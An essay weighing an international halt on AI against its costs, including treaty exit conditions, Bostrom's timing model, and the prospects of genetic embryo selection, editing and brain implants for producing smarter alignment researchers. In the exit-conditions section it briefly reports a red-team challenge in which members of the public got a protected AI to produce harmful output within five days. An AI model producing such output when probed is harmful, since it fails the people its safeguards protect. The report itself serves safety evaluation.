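The computer engineer Wei Dai had argued for enhancing humans first since 2011, but he objected to MIRI's statement. In 2011 he thought MIRI was overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly. In 2024 he thought it was probably overconfident about how hard alignment is. He put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeded at about the same. He counted as doom any outcome that loses most of the future's potential value. These estimates leave a 25% chance of a good future, which he thought was more than enough reason to pause AI.

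Dai's other objection is that if civilisation can't tell whether alignment research is real, politicians can't tell whether Yudkowsky is right about its difficulty. A few apparent successes would destroy MIRI's credibility and might discredit everyone else who wants a pause. Dai would put more weight on other dangers, such as humans being too unwise to be trusted with godlike power even if their AI obeys them.

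A MIRI staff member replied that the organisation should say what it believes, and should lose credibility if its predictions fail. Politicians also don't need to know that alignment is generations away, because they can see for themselves that nobody has solved it and that experts disagree about how to do it. The staff member was wary of emphasising the risk of bad people using AI, because a government that thinks anyone can control superintelligence will want to get it before its enemies do.

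The reply deals well with Dai's point about persuasion but less well with the one about overconfidence. A halt is easy to defend if alignment might be very hard, but waiting decades for smarter humans makes sense only if alignment is almost certainly very hard or the wait does little harm.

One writer of the AI Futures Project's scenario doubts that enhancement matters as much as its supporters think. The writer argues that today's most intelligent people don't avoid building superintelligence, that many of them work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that enhanced children might grow up to race to build it even faster. The writer thinks better public reasoning, open-source lie detectors and putting the burden of proof on developers could prepare the world as well. A supporter of enhancement replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the racers, and would find ways to do so that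 nobody has thought of.

Time is a more serious problem. A child conceived on the day a halt began would probably not do important research for 25 years. If Lifland's estimate of a 35–40% risk of decline held for every five-year period, the halt would have only about a 10% chance of lasting that long without declining. An agreement that survived its first years might become more stable, and the Biological Weapons Convention has formally lasted for more than 50 years. But Lifland guesses that a halt would be somewhat less stable than Plan A, because it would have no advanced AI to help enforce it. Enhancing adults or uploading people would shorten the wait if researchers could make either work.

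### When to end it

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight major agreements, including the main nuclear treaties and the Montreal Protocol. None set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most only explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. An AI halt would need to specify the conditions for ending it, because its supporters expect to lift it.

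Finke judges possible exit conditions by how accurately they track the real danger, how easily everyone can tell that they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. Finke gives the most weight to accuracy, followed by freedom.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Easy to verify | Freedom for governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
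| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country may leave after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Decide on the conditions later | Depends on the conditions | Depends on the conditions | High | Medium |

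Each of these conditions has weaknesses. If the halt had a fixed end date, companies could prepare for it and then race. If the halt ended after a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted it to continue could cause incidents on purpose, and a decade without incidents from weak models would be little evidence that strong ones are safe. Safety progress is the most accurate condition, but it is hard to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI produce harmful output. None of them defeated it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If passing the first test had been an exit condition, the halt might have ended too early.

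Countries could also ask a council of experts whether ending the halt would noticeably raise the risk of extinction over, say, the next 25 years. Finke expects governments to resist this, because they might weigh the dangers differently from the council and would be giving up a decision they regard as theirs.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the question. Members would accept a limit on training compute now and create an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The MIRI draft, by contrast, states some of its conditions in advance.

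| | Finke's recommendation | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | No end date |
| What would allow AI to advance | Conditions that the new organisation proposes and members accept | Includes a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project |
| If members can't agree | They extend it by 2 years or end it | The halt continues |
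| Notice for leaving | 4 months | 12 months |

The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might suddenly build one, and wants members to be able to respond in time. If no outsider could do this, Finke would give members no right to leave.

The most important difference is what happens if members disagree. Under the MIRI draft, a government that wants to resume has to persuade the others or openly withdraw. Under Finke's plan, such a government could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. That might make reluctant governments more willing to sign, but it would leave cautious governments in a weak position when the agreement expires.

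Finke's schedule also rules out some of the plans above. A seven-year schedule starting in 2029 would end in 2036, just after Plan A reaches its long pause, when a child conceived at the start would be about six. Anyone who wants smarter humans to solve alignment needs an agreement much closer to MIRI's.

### The cost of waiting

Alexander thinks a slowdown shouldn't last too long, partly because collapse, hidden projects and improving methods threaten any ban. He also points out that a world without advanced AI would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats. The longer humanity spends on alignment, the less dangerous AI becomes, but the more time there is for something else to go wrong. Alexander guesses that further delay would start to do more harm than good after decades, but not centuries.

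The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more personal argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI, but he now stresses that everyone alive will die anyway without a medical revolution. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In the paper, he considers only the interests of people who already exist.

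Suppose a successful superintelligence reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. People could then expect to live for about another 1,400 years, compared with an average of about 40 now. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it today gives people an average of

1,400 × (1 − *p*) years

This is more than 40 if *p* is below about 97%. On these assumptions, even someone almost as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should prefer superintelligence now to no superintelligence ever.

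Most people who want a halt propose building superintelligence later, when it would be safer. About 0.75% of the people alive today die each year. By Bostrom's kind of reasoning, another year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it would cut the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. If *d* is the yearly death rate and safety research reduces the risk at a continuous rate *k*, launching when the risk has fallen to *d* / (*d* + *k*) maximises the expected number of survivors. The table applies this rule, which comes from a simplified version of Bostrom's model.

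| Risk if launched today | Research cuts the risk by 1% of its value a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 2 years |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 10 years | Wait 4 years |
| 50% | Wait 16 years | Wait 19 years | Wait 6 years |

The table slightly overstates the longest waits, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. Still, it shows that a halt of several years can be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about those people, depending on how dangerous superintelligence is today and how quickly research makes it safer.

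Waiting for enhanced researchers looks much worse by this standard. Roughly a quarter of the people alive today would die during a 30-year halt. Even if the halt removed the danger completely, it would reduce deaths among them only if the risk of launching now was above about 25%. Yudkowsky thinks the risk is higher than that, but the median expert's estimate is lower.

Bostrom's full model also accounts for better quality of life, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and the possibility that the thousandth year of life is worth less than the fiftieth. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes waiting less attractive, since the old and sick have the least time. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the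 actual system to study. His strategy is closer to Plan A than to an immediate halt, though Plan A takes much longer. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The strongest answer to Bostrom is that future people matter too. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and extinction would prevent all of their lives. Bostrom made this argument himself in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he calculated that a utilitarian would accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He deliberately leaves future generations out of the 2026 paper. Many people who reject utilitarianism would still care whether their grandchildren had a world to live in.

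The acceptable risk also depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence doubled the 40 years that people have left, launching now would be better than never launching only if the risk were below 50%. If it added ten years, the limit would be 20%.

A halt would not stop medical progress either. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing AI could drive years of innovation and growth once companies built enough data centres to use it fully. Kokotajlo expects even AI frozen at today's level to change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. The MIRI draft would also leave room for specialised medical AI. So slower progress during a halt could still save some of the people whom superintelligence would have saved.

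Finally, patients choose whether to have surgery, whereas a few companies and governments would be making this choice for eight billion people, most of whom have never been asked. Bostrom could fairly reply that a halt also imposes a choice on dying people who would gladly take the risk. An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old have good reason to want different launch dates, and we can't decide whose preference should count for more by calculating average life expectancy.

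## Genetic enhancement

The plan to leave alignment to smarter people requires a way to produce them. Most proposals start with embryos, because a change to an embryo's DNA can reach every cell of the future adult. A useful target is a gain of 30 IQ points, or two standard deviations, which would put an average child ahead of about 98% of people. Companies already sell embryo selection for intelligence, but it offers a much smaller gain.

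### Polygenic scores

Thousands of common genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a small amount, usually less than 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. Geneticists find these variants by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They can then add up the effects of the variants a person carries to get that person's polygenic score.

The usual measure of a score is the share of the variance in IQ that it explains. A score that explains 10% has a correlation of about 0.32 with IQ. A person whose score is one standard deviation higher than another's will have an IQ nearly 5 points higher on average, but the person with the lower score will often have the higher IQ.

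Polygenic scores have improved as studies have grown. In 2018 the best ones explained about 5% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. They now explain up to 11%, according to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, by Lin and colleagues. One commercial score reached 16% on a reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large health study.

However, parents choosing an embryo are comparing siblings, and scores work less well within a family. One reason is that siblings differ less. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, which produces only about half of the genetic variance found among unrelated people.

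The other reason is that a score also picks up influences other than a child's own genes. Parents who carry variants linked to success at school tend to have more money and books, so their children do better partly because of their home. Groups with different ancestry may also differ in both their DNA and their schooling. Neither of these helps predict differences between siblings. Emily Merchant of UC Davis notes that the latest score for years of education explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour.

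Researchers disagree about the size of this loss for intelligence. Lin and colleagues found that about half of the predictive power came from differences between families. The makers of the commercial score tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings and found a smaller loss. The score's correlation with the reasoning test was 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 within families, so the variance it explained fell only from 16% to 13%. The makers had deliberately left out data on years of education, which predicts especially poorly within families.

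They also corrected for noise in the Biobank's test, which has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes. This raises the figures substantially: they estimated that the score explains about 21% of the variance in underlying ability within families. The correction is standard, and it is the right one for parents who care more about ability than about performance on a short test. But the company keeps its method for building the score secret, so nobody outside can reproduce the score and check it.

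### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs in the laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. A typical cycle gives about five viable embryos. A laboratory can test a few cells from each, calculate polygenic scores, and let the parents pick the highest. Compared with picking at random, the average gain in IQ points is

gain = *E*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*² / 2)

Here *R*² is the share of variance that the score explains in the population, counting only the effects of a person's own genes. Dividing by two allows for the smaller differences between siblings, and multiplying by 15 converts the result to IQ points. *E*(*n*) is the expected distance of the best of *n* random draws above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

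Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a score that explains 10% of the variance in IQ, gives an expected gain of about 5 points over the average embryo. The score's variance among siblings is about half its variance in the population, so its standard deviation among the embryos is √0.05 × 15, or about 3.4 IQ points. The highest of ten is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and 3.4 × 1.54 is about 5.

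Published estimates differ mainly in the value of *R*² that they assume:

- Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated embryos from the DNA of real people, using a score that explained 4.3%. They found gains of about 2.5 points from five embryos and 3 from ten.
- The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, took 14% as the ceiling for any score of the usual kind, based on a large study of siblings.
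- Nucleus Genomics, an American company, reports 19% for the model it launched in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) gives the company's figures.
- *Embryo selection*, a long analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen, used 33%, an estimate of everything that common variants could explain.
- Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 paper *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* began much of this discussion, used 50%, as if a score could capture nearly all the inherited differences.

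The table puts each assumption into the formula.

| Variance explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (Karavani and colleagues) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 14% (Gusev) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| 19% (Nucleus) | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| 33% (Branwen) | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 19.7 |
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

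Gusev's 14% ceiling and Nucleus's 19% figure are closer than they look, because Nucleus corrected for the noisy test and Gusev did not. If the tests behind Gusev's ceiling were as noisy as the Biobank's, the same correction would raise it to about 23%, and a score at 19% would be close to the limit. The 14 points Nucleus advertises is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, or 7 points.

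No gain in the table reaches 30 points, and adding embryos helps very little. Going from ten embryos to a thousand would only about double a couple's gain. To gain 30 points, they would need more than ten billion embryos with the 19% score. Even with Shulman and Bostrom's nearly perfect score, they would need almost 20,000, which would take several thousand cycles of IVF. Better scores wouldn't produce a 30-point gain from ten embryos either, because the embryos don't vary enough.

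Couples are also likely to gain less than the table shows. Some embryos fail to implant, so parents may end up with their second or third choice. Most scores are also based on data from people of European ancestry. The commercial score's association with test results was about a third weaker in African American children and about 40% weaker in East Asian American children, though the second figure comes from only 136 children.

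Results for individual children would also vary widely. Karavani and colleagues considered a couple of average IQ who choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a genetic score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. Their child would have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125 and a one-in-four chance of being below average. The same researchers studied 28 large families and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

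### Who sells it

In 2021 the American company Genomic Prediction announced the first child chosen with polygenic scores. Its rivals now include Orchid, which screens for disease, and Herasight. Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that Herasight also screens for height, longevity and IQ. Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with the line "IQ is 50% genetic". Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced a new model with the words "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too."

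A week before that launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening of embryos is unproven and that clinics should not offer it yet. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, lists similar warnings from several other professional bodies.

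Even if the companies' numbers are right, their product would do little for a plan that needs brilliant researchers. Suppose 100,000 babies a year, roughly as many as American IVF clinics produce, gained 7 IQ points each. About 580 of them would have an IQ above 145, compared with 135 without selection. The country's 3.6 million annual births already include nearly 5,000 such children.

### Repeated selection

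A couple's ten embryos are only a small sample of what their genes, or other people's, could produce. Animal breeders get past this limit by selecting again in every generation. Breeding people that way would take centuries, but laboratories might one day do the equivalent with cells in dishes.

1. Make embryos from several couples and pick the best one from each.
2. Grow stem cells from those embryos, and turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm.
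3. Combine them into a new batch of embryos, pick the best again, and repeat.

Only the last embryo would go into a womb, so each round might take months instead of 25 years. If every round gained 7 points, as with the 19% score, five rounds would gain about 35. Shulman and Bostrom calculated gains of up to 65 points from five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten, and up to 130 from ten rounds, though they expected diminishing returns.

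The method needs embryos from several unrelated couples to avoid inbreeding. If four couples contributed, each person would supply on average an eighth of the child's DNA, about as much as a great-grandparent does.

The hard part is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. The cells have to go through *meiosis*, the division that shuffles the chromosomes and halves their number, and acquire the chemical marks that tell an embryo which genes to use. Japanese scientists did this with mice in 2016 and got healthy pups, although only a few of the embryos survived. With human stem cells, researchers have induced the early steps of meiosis but were still trying in 2026 to make working eggs. Errors in the chemical marks might also build up from one round to the next, and nobody would see their effects until a child had grown up.

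The scores would also become less accurate. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but are usually inherited with a nearby variant that has one. Each round of shuffling separates some of these pairs, so a score that worked well on the first batch of embryos would work less well on the fifth.

### Choosing chromosomes

Parents who pick one of ten embryos have to take all its chromosomes together, good and bad. If scientists could instead choose the best of ten versions of every chromosome from each parent, the gain would be about 6.5 times larger. (It would be 6.6 times larger, the square root of 44, if the 44 non-sex chromosomes were all equally variable.) In a single generation, the gain would rise from 5 IQ points to 33 with a genetic score that explains 10% of the variation in IQ, and from 7 points to 46 with one that explains 19%.

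This calculation explains much of the optimism about genetic enhancement, but no laboratory has reported carrying out the procedure with a human embryo. Reading a cell's DNA normally destroys the cell, so scientists would need to identify the chromosomes without opening it. They would then have to move whole chromosomes between cells. Biologists have done that with cultured cells for decades, but they often damage the chromosome in the process.

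Choosing an embryo's chromosomes is still a long way off. In 2025, scientists at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and made each egg discard half of the chromosomes. They made 82 eggs this way and fertilised them. About 9% grew for around six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes because the eggs had discarded them at random, a step that scientists would have to control to choose which chromosomes remain.

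### Editing many variants

Editing changes the DNA itself, so parents would not be limited to the variants they carry. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated that changing the ten variants with the largest effects would cut a person's lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. Editing five sites would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. They also report that embryo selection would need tens of thousands of embryos per couple to change a trait by one standard deviation.

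These results depend on rare variants that give strong protection. Visscher and colleagues made no such calculation for intelligence, where the known variants have much smaller effects. If each edit added 0.15 points, a gain of 30 points would take about 200 successful edits. Even with a 99% chance of success per edit, an embryo would have only a 13% chance of getting all 200.

Scientists also need to know which variants to change. Many variants in a score are only inherited alongside the ones that affect the trait, so editing them would achieve nothing or do unexpected harm. For a trait such as IQ, the gain shrinks in proportion to the share of wrong targets, so if half were wrong, the 200 edits would give 15 points. Visscher and colleagues write that researchers know very few causal variants for common diseases with certainty, and expect this to change within a generation. They think editing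 tens or hundreds of variants at once might become possible in about 30 years.

Embryo editing made modest progress in 2026. The original form of CRISPR, the standard editing tool, cuts both strands of the DNA, which can destroy a whole chromosome in embryos. *Base editing* changes one letter without cutting both strands. In June, Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported using it on two genes in early human embryos without the widespread damage that CRISPR had caused. Amander Clark, a biologist at UCLA, had thought six years earlier that editing embryos was a non-starter. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) quotes her as saying that the work "restores the possibility" of editing embryos for therapy.

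*Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*, published in Biopolitical Times by a group that opposes heritable editing, describes the remaining problems. Egli's team found edits in the wrong places and embryos in which only some cells carried the change. The team also discovered new ways editing can stop an embryo from developing. Nucleus plans to pay for the next phase.

One way to avoid the errors would be to edit stem cells, read the DNA of many copies, keep one without errors, and grow eggs or sperm from it. That last step is also the one missing from repeated selection. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a survey by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, treats the chemical marks as a central problem for both selection and editing. A laboratory that could reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells would bring most of the stronger methods within reach.

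### How far the gains would go

Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who now runs the Berkeley Genomics Project, is among the most optimistic people in this field. He thinks that in the first generation, genetic methods could very likely raise intelligence by 2 standard deviations and fairly likely by 3 to 6 or more. For an average couple's children, that would mean IQs from 130 to 190 or more. About one person in a billion would score 190 naturally. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 roadmap by the founders of a start-up, is also optimistic, and describes the field as so neglected that amateurs can do new research.

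Chicken breeding suggests that large gains are possible. At eight weeks, a 2005 broiler chicken weighed more than four times as much as one from a 1957 line on the same feed. No chicken of the 1950s came close to that weight, so breeders went far outside the natural range by accumulating variants with small effects. Visscher and colleagues note that most genetic effects add up in both humans and laboratory animals. But modern broilers often have leg and heart problems.

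Many variants that lower the risk of one disease raise the risk of another, and the same could be true of variants that raise IQ. The evidence so far is reassuring. In tests on several thousand American children, those with high scores for intelligence had fewer symptoms of ADHD and no more signs of autism. But these children had ordinary combinations of variants, and a problem might appear only in a child with far more IQ-raising variants than anyone has had. Visscher and colleagues modelled traits for which natural selection favours the middle of the range, and found that a large change could make people substantially less healthy or less fertile.

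**Untested combinations.** Variants might also interact harmfully, and population studies would miss this if the combination was rare. A child with 200 edits would have a combination that nobody had ever had. Using only combinations that some living person already has seems a sensible precaution when editing against disease, but it would rule out the largest gains in intelligence.

The projected gains assume that the 200th variant adds as much as the first, which Benson-Tilsen names as the main uncertainty. If many of the variants improve the same process in the brain, their combined effect may reach a limit. Geneticists also don't fully understand what the scores measure. Gusev points to a study in which variants linked to higher IQ in children were linked to lower IQ when their parents carried them. He suspects hidden distortions in the data more than a real reversal, but such distortions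 would also affect embryo selection based on the scores.

**The meaning of very high IQ scores.** IQ is a person's rank in the population, converted to a scale with an average of 100. Test makers try their questions on a few thousand people, of whom perhaps one or two have an IQ above 150, so a score of 190 has no clear meaning. An embryo selected for its predicted score on the Biobank test might grow into an adult who is exceptionally good at short verbal and numerical puzzles but only somewhat better at research.

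Differences in test scores seem to matter even within the top 1%. American psychologists followed people who had scored in the top 1% on a mathematics test at about 13. The highest quarter of this group went on to earn more doctorates and patents than the lowest quarter. This supports the value of raising IQ from 135 to 150, but it isn't evidence about an IQ of 190. Alignment may also depend on judgement and intellectual honesty, which the tests don't measure.

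The doubts apply more to a gain of 6 standard deviations than to one of 2. Even if diminishing returns halved the projected gains, a method designed to add 60 IQ points would still add 30. Producing a few thousand researchers would not require many children. If the children of average couples gained 30 points, about one in six would have an IQ above 145, so 20,000 such children would include more than 3,000 above that level.

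### Law and ethics

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV. He had used the original form of CRISPR, broken Chinese regulations and failed to get proper consent from the parents. Doctors also had safer ways to protect the girls from infection. Scientists across the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

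Hunt counts 70 countries whose laws rule out heritable editing. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention forbids heritable changes to the genome in the countries that have joined it. The United States has no direct ban, but every year Congress stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications, which has the same effect. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines seemed to allow heritable editing, but the ethics council withdrew that section in 2025. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), a national dialogue on whether to allow it began in October.

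In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They had good reason to object, since their treatments change only the patient and another scandal could damage the whole field. The biologist Paul Knoepfler has since proposed a moratorium that would renew automatically every ten years. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply to Visscher and colleagues in the same journal, argues that even editing to prevent disease carries considerable risk for uncertain benefits.

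Selection has fewer legal obstacles. Many countries allow clinics to test embryos only for serious diseases, but American law leaves the choice of traits to parents and clinics. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) recommends that governments consider prohibiting selection by polygenic score, with a possible later exception for serious diseases of adulthood. Ishii worries that parents will treat children as products and blame them for falling short of the prediction.

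The oldest ethical objection comes from the history of eugenics. In the early twentieth century, governments in Germany, the United States and elsewhere sterilised people they considered unfit, including many with intellectual disabilities, and Nazi Germany went on to murder many such people. Defenders of enhancement reply that those programmes were wrong because they were coercive, and that parents would now choose freely. That answers part of the objection, but a government that wanted a few thousand alignment researchers by a certain date would have a strong motive to pressure parents. The children could not consent, and they would grow up knowing what others expected of them.

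Enhancement could also widen inequality. In a model by Visscher and colleagues, inequality in disease risk rises until roughly half the population has edited genomes, then begins to fall. Inequality in ability would probably follow the same pattern, and a small enhanced group could also gain great power.

Public opinion varies more than the laws do. In one international survey, 64% of people in India supported editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country polled. Visscher and colleagues think that if one country went ahead, others might feel pressure to follow. This helps the plan in one respect, because enhancement needs only one state to go ahead, while a halt on AI needs every capable state to hold back. But many of the governments that would have to sign a ban on AI now forbid heritable editing, and they might not agree to a plan that relied on another country allowing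 it.

### How long it would take

Even a perfect method would take decades to produce a researcher, because the child would have to grow up first. The table's estimates are based on a child being born a year after the method is ready and starting important work at 25. That age is not especially pessimistic, since Terence Tao, one of the most gifted mathematicians alive, became a full professor at 24.

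| Method | Ready | First births | First researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a couple's embryos, for a gain of 5 to 7 points | Now | 2027 | 2052 |
| Stronger methods, if they take the two decades Benson-Tilsen considers plausible | 2045 | 2046 | 2071 |
| Editing tens or hundreds of variants, on the forecast by Visscher and colleagues | 2055 | 2056 | 2081 |

These dates don't include time for safety checks. Doctors would want to see that the first few children were healthy before making thousands more, and ten years of observation would push the dates in the later rows to 2081 and 2091. Problems that appear only in adulthood would still be discovered too late to prevent those births.

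A large research programme could bring the stronger methods forward, and existing AI might speed up the biology, but no research can shorten the wait for children to grow up. If the methods worked by 2035, the first enhanced researchers would be ready in 2061. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI by 2050 without a halt, so the ban would have to hold for decades before anyone benefited from it. At the failure rate that gave a 25-year halt about a 10% chance of lasting, a 45-year halt would have a 1–2% chance.

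## Enhancing people already alive

A treatment for adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up, and it could go to people who already work on alignment. If one were ready ten years into a halt, the halt would have about a 40% chance of lasting that long, assuming the same failure rate that gave a 45-year halt a 1–2% chance. But no existing method comes near a gain of 30 IQ points, and the more ambitious ones face problems that embryo editing avoids.

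### Drugs, schooling and training

Some students and programmers take prescription stimulants to work better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled experiments in which healthy adults took a drug or a placebo and then did laboratory tests of memory, attention and self-control. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved scores by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, by 0.12. Amphetamine had no reliable effect. The gains would be about 3 and 2 points on the IQ scale, but they were measured on short tasks soon after a dose.

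The drugs may not help at all with harder problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers each of these drugs and a placebo on different days, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack of limited capacity. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but they were no more likely to find the best answer. Those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate, which is discouraging for a plan to give the drugs to very able researchers.

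Schooling has a larger effect, though it is hard to measure because brighter students stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, using only studies with some way to account for this.

| How the studies isolated the effect | IQ points per extra year | Average age when tested |
|---|---|---|
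| Comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |
| Using laws that made pupils stay in school longer | 2.1 | 48 |
| Comparing adults who had the same scores when young | 1.2 | 63 |

Nobody has checked whether the large gains in the first row last into adulthood. The third row matters most for adults because it includes university, but it is the least secure. Suppose two 18-year-olds both score 115, and only one goes to university. The one who goes is more likely to have had an off day on the first test, so a later test would show a gain even if university had no effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob accept that they probably controlled only partly for earlier ability, and *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises the possibility that higher education has no effect on intelligence.

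Even at 2 IQ points a year, gaining 30 points would take 15 more years of education. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the yearly gains add up. Most alignment researchers have already spent about 20 years in education, so they have probably had most of the benefit.

Brain training is meant to work within weeks. The most studied exercise is the *n-back*, in which a player watches a sequence and spots when an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Au and colleagues (2015) pooled 20 studies of healthy young adults and found an average gain of 0.24 standard deviations, or 3 to 4 IQ points, on tests of reasoning. Dougherty, Hamovitz and Tidwell (2016) reanalysed the same studies and found good evidence of a gain only where the comparison group had done nothing. Where that group had practised something else, the evidence favoured no effect. Owen and colleagues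 (2010) had 11,430 people train online for six weeks. The participants improved at the games they played but not on other tests, even closely related ones.

### Brain–computer interfaces

A *brain–computer interface* (BCI) connects the brain directly to a machine. Most implants only read brain activity. Their electrodes sit in or on the part of the brain that controls movement and pick up the electrical pulses of nearby neurons while a person tries to move a hand or speak. Software learns which patterns go with which movements or sounds. Other implants can write to the brain by sending small currents that make neurons fire, which may make a person feel a touch or see a spot of light.

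University teams have long implanted arrays of about 100 electrodes in the brain. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and Paradromics' has 421. Synchron's has only 16, but surgeons can insert it through a blood vessel without opening the skull. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each of these devices records only a tiny sample of its activity.

According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, the company had 21 participants in January 2026 and was running trials in four countries. One participant fed himself with a robotic arm, and a paralysed medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. In late October, Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours with a participant who can no longer speak. They connected the implant's synthetic voice to his phone calls and let him give tasks to Grok, Musk's AI, by thought. Neuralink also reported that one person in its speech trial reached 75 words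 a minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8%. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) cautions that this result comes from a prototype and has no scientific or regulatory certification.

The table compares these speeds with that of a university implant, described in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and with the typing speeds of 168,000 volunteers, reported by The New York Times (2024).

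| Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| University typing implant, better of two participants | 22 |
| Neuralink, imagining finger movements | up to 40 |
| Average person typing | 51 |
| Neuralink, attempting to speak | 75 |
| Very fast typist | 120 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 |

Communicating at 75 words a minute is a huge improvement for people who can't speak, but for everyone else it would be slower and less accurate than talking, and it would require brain surgery.

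Moving a cursor is the one task in which implants may have overtaken healthy hands. Engineers score it in bits per second, which combines the speed and accuracy of choosing targets. Neuralink says an able-bodied person with a mouse manages 8 to 10, and in October it announced a record of 11.32. According to Chip's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, so their numbers are hard to compare. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, mouse users scored only about 5 to 6, and users of Brainfingers, which needs no surgery, scored less than 0.5.

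These achievements restore a lost function. The participants' brains can still plan a sentence or a movement, and the implant carries the plan past a damaged nerve or muscle. To exceed normal ability, an implant would have to improve the planning itself, which no trial has attempted. Musk expects the output of his implants to "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Whether faster output would make anyone more intelligent depends on how fast people think.

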